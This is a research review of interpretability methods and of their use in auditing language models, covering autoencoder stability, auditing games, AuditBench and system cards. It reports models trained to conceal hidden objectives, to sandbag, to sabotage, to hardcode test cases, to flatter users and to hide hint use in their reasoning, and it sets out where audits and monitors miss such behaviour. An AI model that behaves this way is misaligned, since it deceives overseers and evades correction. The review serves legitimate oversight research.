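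*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports much better stability in PaliGemma 2, a model that reads images and text. Across two runs, 84% of features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. But more than 99.5% of features had their best match at the same index. Separate random starts would give features unrelated indices, so both runs probably began from the same dictionary, which makes this a much easier test of stability.

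### From a new dictionary to a new graph

Li measured how much of an attribution graph for Pythia-70M can be reproduced after retraining the autoencoders with a new random seed. Matching each feature to at most one feature from the other seed reproduced 22% of the graph, measured by squared edge weights. Writing each feature as a combination of several features from the other seed reproduced 57%.

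For the features active on a prompt, which are the part of the graph people normally look at, these combinations reproduced 85%. That fell to 47% when Li used only the second dictionary's active features. Most of the loss came from features in the second dictionary that were just below the cut-off for being active. Two graphs can therefore look quite different even when their dictionaries contain much of the same information.

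Coarser results can be more stable. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) used dictionaries to choose attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Three seeds gave almost identical rankings and the same selected heads. In another vision model, InternVL, the overlap between two runs fell from 1.0 at the shallowest selected layer to 0.25 at the deepest. Ablating InternVL's chosen heads also had no effect, so there may have been no localised circuit to find.

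### Using a catalogue on a changed model

Training a new dictionary for every version of a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse the old one after fine-tuning. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) assumes, citing earlier work, that a feature usually keeps its meaning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) treats any change in a feature's activity as a real change in the model. The change does come from the model, since the dictionary is the same. But a feature might become more active because fine-tuning has given a new concept a similar direction, and its old label would then be wrong.

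The evidence on reconstruction is fairly encouraging. *DLM-Scope* (2026) took autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by diffusion, and tested them on the instruction-tuned version. They reconstructed activations about as well as newly trained autoencoders at every layer tested except the deepest.

Reconstruction can get much worse after other changes. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reused published autoencoders after removing half of a model's weights. In Gemma 3 1B, the unexplained share of the variance rose from 1.1% to 2.4% with one pruning method and to 7.7% with a cruder one. The cruder method also reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. An auditor could easily conclude from the inactive features that the model no longer uses the concepts they represent.

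A small overall change can also include the features that matter most. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studied models that misbehave broadly after narrow fine-tuning. Average activity changed in only 7–27% of features, but these included manipulation and jailbreak features, which became more active, and refusal features, which became less active.

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B to use hints about the right answer without mentioning them in its written reasoning. They then reused the original model's cross-layer transcoders on the trained model. Reconstruction was worst in layers 20 to 23, which suggests that training had added something there. But the signal specific to reading the hint was only about a tenth of the total change, so the transcoders couldn't separate it from harmless changes in format.

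Singhal and Kumar also found that the reconstruction errors were very similar for correct and incorrect hints (a correlation of 0.97). They conclude that the model conceals hints in the same way whatever the hints say. However, the format changes alone could produce this correlation, since they make up most of the signal in both cases.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids blindly reusing a dictionary by training one set of features for four language models from different families. The shared features explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries, and their labels carried over between models. To add another model, the method keeps the features and labels fixed and trains only the parts that translate that model's activations into the shared features. The comparison of label quality covers only labels that had already passed a clarity test, so the excluded labels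 may transfer less well.

### Circuits across training and model size

A circuit's algorithm can stay the same while its parts change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped after about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept using the same three-step algorithm for indirect object identification. The larger models used a similar algorithm, with small differences in the types of head.

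A list of heads can therefore go out of date while a description of the algorithm remains correct. But Tigges and colleagues studied one family of models on simple tasks, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that, in OLMo-2-1B, circuits for different prompts in the same task shared the most components within the first 32 billion tokens of training, and that this overlap then declined.

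Instruction tuning appears to change the individual parts of a circuit more than the layers they are in. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's answer towards it. Base and instruction-tuned models shared about two thirds of their top-ranked edges, mostly in the same layers. However, small circuits transferred less reliably between the two versions than between prompts with high and low numbers in one model.

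*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) found that only 8–29% of the neurons in a circuit were the same before and after instruction tuning. For refusals, the figures were 8.5% in Llama 3.2 1B and 14% in Qwen 2.5 3B. The neurons stayed concentrated in similar layers, but in the tuned Llama model this was true of all three tasks, so it is weak evidence that the refusal mechanism survived.

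Fine-tuning may not be responsible for all of these differences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task within a single model and found average overlaps of only 0.30–0.66. To measure the effect of fine-tuning, researchers would also need to repeat the search on the unchanged model and see how much the circuit varies.

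### Measured and assumed links

Researchers have measured several links between stages, though mostly in small models and one link at a time.

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Choice of prompts → edges in a circuit | Measured on several tasks |
| Edges → steering vector | Measured with two draws of examples in one model |
| Dictionary seed → attribution graph | Measured in one model with 70 million parameters |
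| Predicted feature changes → model's output | Measured on one task in the same model |
| Fine-tuning → quality of reconstruction | Measured in a few models |
| Fine-tuning → accuracy of old labels | Mostly assumed when the dictionary is unchanged |
| Errors in labels and edges → errors in the whole explanation | Assumed |

The last link determines whether the 41% in the first example is too low or too high. Researchers could measure it by running a complete pipeline on models with known circuits, such as those in InterpBench, and counting how many whole explanations are correct as well as how many individual labels and edges are.

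## What happens when model audits rely on these tools?

Someone who audits a model mostly needs the final conclusion to be right, even if a few labels or edges along the way are wrong. An auditing game directly tests whether auditors reach the right conclusion. One team trains a behaviour into a model, and a second team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The first team can score the second because it knows the answer, whereas in a real audit nobody can be sure whether there was anything to find.

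### The first large game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a game in which teams tried to find a language model's hidden objective. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, and the model had also learned to conceal it, according to *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*. Reward models predict how people would rate an answer, and developers use them to score a language model's answers during training. Three of the four human teams detected the objective, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. The tools in the game included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts, such as asking the model to write the user's next message.

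Sparse autoencoders initially looked like the best tool for this task. But Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, had proved a good baseline. Marks took this mainly as a sign that interpretability is needed less often than expected, since training data turned out to be easier to understand without it. Semantic search requires access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

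Human auditors can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the model's hidden objective. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play the same game many times. In one run, an agent used interpretability tools to guess that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to finding the objective. However, Bricken and colleagues also used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

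These results come from auditing a model that did have something hidden to find, whereas *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) had auditors examine a mix of normal models and models that sandbag, meaning they hide their abilities during tests. In the first phase, the auditors wrongly flagged all three normal models, mostly because the other team had given the models odd but harmless habits. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but habits such as using double negatives also triggered them. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, so the game provides no evidence about how well autoencoders work in a blind audit.

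### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made auditing games repeatable on a larger scale with AuditBench, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The researchers taught the model each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalises actual confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

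The auditor is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can always chat with the model it is investigating, and it usually has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if a language model judges that at least one guess describes that behaviour. The agent gets 16 runs per model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

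Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the model. Prefilling makes the model begin its answer with chosen words, user sampling makes it write the user's message, and text completion makes it continue a text outside the chat format. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once, and the agent reads all the results. Petri is an automated red-teaming tool that looks for bad behaviour in long conversations. Honesty steering uses a steering vector to make the model more honest.

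| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit for any type of model. More generally, tools that use a model's internals helped only on the easiest targets. On models trained with documents and milder training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with conversations and the same milder training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone. Nobody knows which type is most like a future model with a real hidden problem.

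The strongest evidence for autoencoders comes from a model that expresses scepticism about specific AI regulations. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with autoencoder features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent questioned the model about AI policy until the bias became clear. The agent did better on the same model with other tools. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

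The improvement from 1 to 8 is probably real, since the features were clearly relevant, but an auditor shouldn't expect one this large on a new model. If Sheshadri and colleagues had chosen this model in advance, an improvement of this size would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But they picked it as an illustration from 56 models, and a few large differences will appear by chance among that many. It was also one of 12 models they used to tune the filter that selects which features the agent sees.

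The success rates also give little information about false positives. Every model has a planted behaviour, and the agent is not penalised for wrong guesses. If its ten guesses all differ, at most one can describe the planted behaviour, so precision is at most 10% even in a successful run. Some of the other guesses could describe real quirks of the original Llama model, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove.

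### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked the tools' output separately from the agent. Some tools produced relevant evidence but still didn't improve the agent's success rate, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. For the model that hardcodes test cases, the autoencoder found a feature labelled as the input and output format of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. One of the separate checks used a judge that had been told the hidden behaviour. That information makes clues much easier to recognise, so such a check can make a tool look more useful than it is.

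Misleading output can be worse than no output. Under honesty steering, models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and agents spent their time investigating these confessions. Petri's summaries had a similar effect. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Agents also misinterpreted accurate summaries. One model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and agents mistook this for sycophancy even though the summaries described it directly. A wrong or overly broad feature label could easily misdirect an agent in the same way, because the agent sees the label and not the texts behind it.

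Agents also often left good tools unused or used them poorly. In two thirds of the runs where agents had the simple version of text completion, they never used it. For behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed, agents with the simple version succeeded only about 15% of the time. When agents could choose the first words of the model's answer, they often chose words it would probably have said anyway. A stronger agent might make fewer of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding may matter less as agents improve.

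### Predicting what a change will do

For the prediction test they published in August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary models instead of planting it, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B read a script with a function called randomNum(max, min) and answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were called a and b, so the original names apparently caused it.

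For each experiment, a language model reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The test includes only edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15, so that the answers are clear. Some predictors can also use a tool that reads the model's activations. With the autoencoder, they can choose up to 32 tokens at a time and see the labels of the 15 most active features on each. The natural-language autoencoder in the table below describes activations in ordinary sentences.

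The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 questions about Gemma (guessing scores 0.5).

| What the predictor sees | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Allowing more tool calls or showing more tokens didn't help either. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

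The tools did affect the predictors' answers. The sparse autoencoder changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 13% of the edits that mattered and 8% of those that didn't. Most of these changes were to "no effect", which is wrong for the edits that mattered and right for those that didn't, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

The main problem seems to be that the tools show which concepts are active but not which one caused the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 edits that did change the behaviour. Only three of the edits had any description that identified the edited feature of the prompt as the cause. In one case, Gemma filled in the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user hadn't mentioned, copying it from a default setting for a different tool. The descriptions presented Gemma as thinking of famous streamers, so the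 predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

This may explain why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave a concept active even when nothing in the prompt relates to it. For example, if a model has learned to hide a secret word, an auditor can check which concepts are active just before it answers and pick out the one unrelated to the prompt. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often in the prompt, which the predictor can already see. Success on planted behaviours may therefore overstate how much a tool would help with natural ones.

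The result has limits, though. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviours that a change to the prompt could explain, so anyone with access to the model could make the change and observe the effect. Interpretability might be more useful when no such experiment is possible. They also excluded tools that intervene on the model, because an intervention would come close to running the experiment. They did not test attribution graphs, which, unlike lists of active features, are meant to show what causes what. It is not yet known whether graphs would improve the predictions, but this test could help to find out.

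### Interpretability in system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards provide the clearest examples of interpretability being used to assess commercial models. Karvonen and colleagues discuss the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (2026). In both, Anthropic uses interpretability to investigate questions with no known answer, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic hedges most of these examples because nothing else can confirm them.

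In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic "experimented with" activation oracles, attribution graphs and autoencoder features as practical tools. Its interpretability team later reported that even a short transcript can have thousands to millions of active features, many of which concern syntax or other matters unrelated to safety. For Opus 4.6, the team compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features, but still found it unwieldy to study transcripts this way.

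Anthropic used features on a larger scale for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an online digest of the system card, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on one layer of the model and used gradients to find the features that mattered most for a behaviour. These features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b* of the same digest describes a pipeline that used features to monitor samples of training transcripts for deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested.

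In this kind of monitoring, false alarms are easier to correct than missed cases. If the problem is rare, most flags will be wrong, as in the earlier example of screening a catalogue, but someone can read a flagged transcript and dismiss it. If a feature doesn't activate on text that fits its label, nothing is flagged and nobody has a reason to check the text.

Anthropic also tested some interpretations by intervening on the model's activations. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic looked for signs in the activations that the model recognised a test, then suppressed them to see whether its behaviour changed. A change is good evidence that the suppressed representation affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that the label is right, because suppressing a feature for fictional or implausible situations could have the same effect. Suppressing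 unrelated features of similar strength would show whether any disturbance of that size changes the behaviour.

These readings seem to have supported release decisions without determining them. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it based its main alignment claim on an automated assessment, which found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to Opus 4.8's. The system card rates the alignment risk as "very low". A wrong label therefore probably would not have changed the overall conclusion. But if a model behaved well in every test because it recognised that it was being tested, the interpretability results might be the only warning, and their accuracy would matter much more.

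Anthropic has tested the behavioural part of its audits in a blind game. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor identified all five models correctly, but the automated reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Summaries of individual transcripts nearly always mentioned the sabotage, but the system lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them.

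The test was fairly easy because the saboteurs did not try to hide. It was also small, so at 95% confidence, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and clearing both innocent models with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Still, the behavioural audit has at least been tested blind on a set that included innocent models. Running a similar game with and without interpretability tools could show what the tools add to a real audit.

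*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, used attribution to study which features contribute to misaligned answers. Earlier work at the company had selected the features whose activity changed most after harmful fine-tuning. Dupre la Tour and Mossing presented their work as research on the causes of misalignment, not as evidence for releasing a model.

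### Hypotheses, baselines and error rates

Many researchers, including Ameisen and colleagues, treat attribution graphs and features as sources of hypotheses, which they then test in other ways. This makes errors less harmful, since a wrong hypothesis should fail the test. But the tool still has to produce useful hypotheses that people wouldn't have thought of anyway.

Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. The researchers described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In at least 60% of attempts, the published cause was among the first three. The descriptions might have contained hints,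 because they came from people who knew the answers. Still, the result suggests that a list of guesses from a language model is a sensible baseline, and that choosing the right hypothesis may be harder than thinking of it.

A second group wants to judge interpretability by whether it beats simple alternatives at useful tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with unfamiliar jailbreaks. A linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature did worse. Those that used several came close to the linear probe but did less well on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, where the team had expected autoencoders to have an advantage. After this and other negative results, the team gave autoencoder research lower priority, though it still considers autoencoders useful for exploring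 mysterious failures.

The autoencoder did help the team notice that harmful and harmless prompts in its data had different formatting, which a probe could have exploited. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well. They call for rigorous tests against strong baselines.

Marks disagrees with part of this argument. Even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at classifying prompts, so losing to a probe is weak evidence of how well an autoencoder represents a model's concepts. Marks sees more promise in cases where nobody can collect data that isolates the problem. For example, a model might tell people what it believes is true or what it thinks those people believe. If the two always coincide in the available data, a probe can't learn the difference, but someone who understands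 the model's features might separate them. Another participant doubts that this would happen often in practice, since researchers could put the same effort into creating better data. They disagree largely about whether future models will have problems that behavioural tests and simple probes can't detect.

A third approach is to set statistical standards. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report how much a circuit varies, and Korznikov and colleagues compare autoencoders with partly random ones. It would make sense for a regulator to require both before accepting a feature or circuit as evidence, but neither measures how often a whole audit is wrong. A regulator would also need to know how often auditors clear a dangerous model or flag a harmless one.

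Existing auditing games are too small to answer this question. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are not enough to estimate detection rates or give statistical guarantees. To show with 95% confidence that an audit flags fewer than 5% of harmless models, auditors would have to clear 59 harmless models in a row. AuditBench has 56 models, and none of them is harmless.
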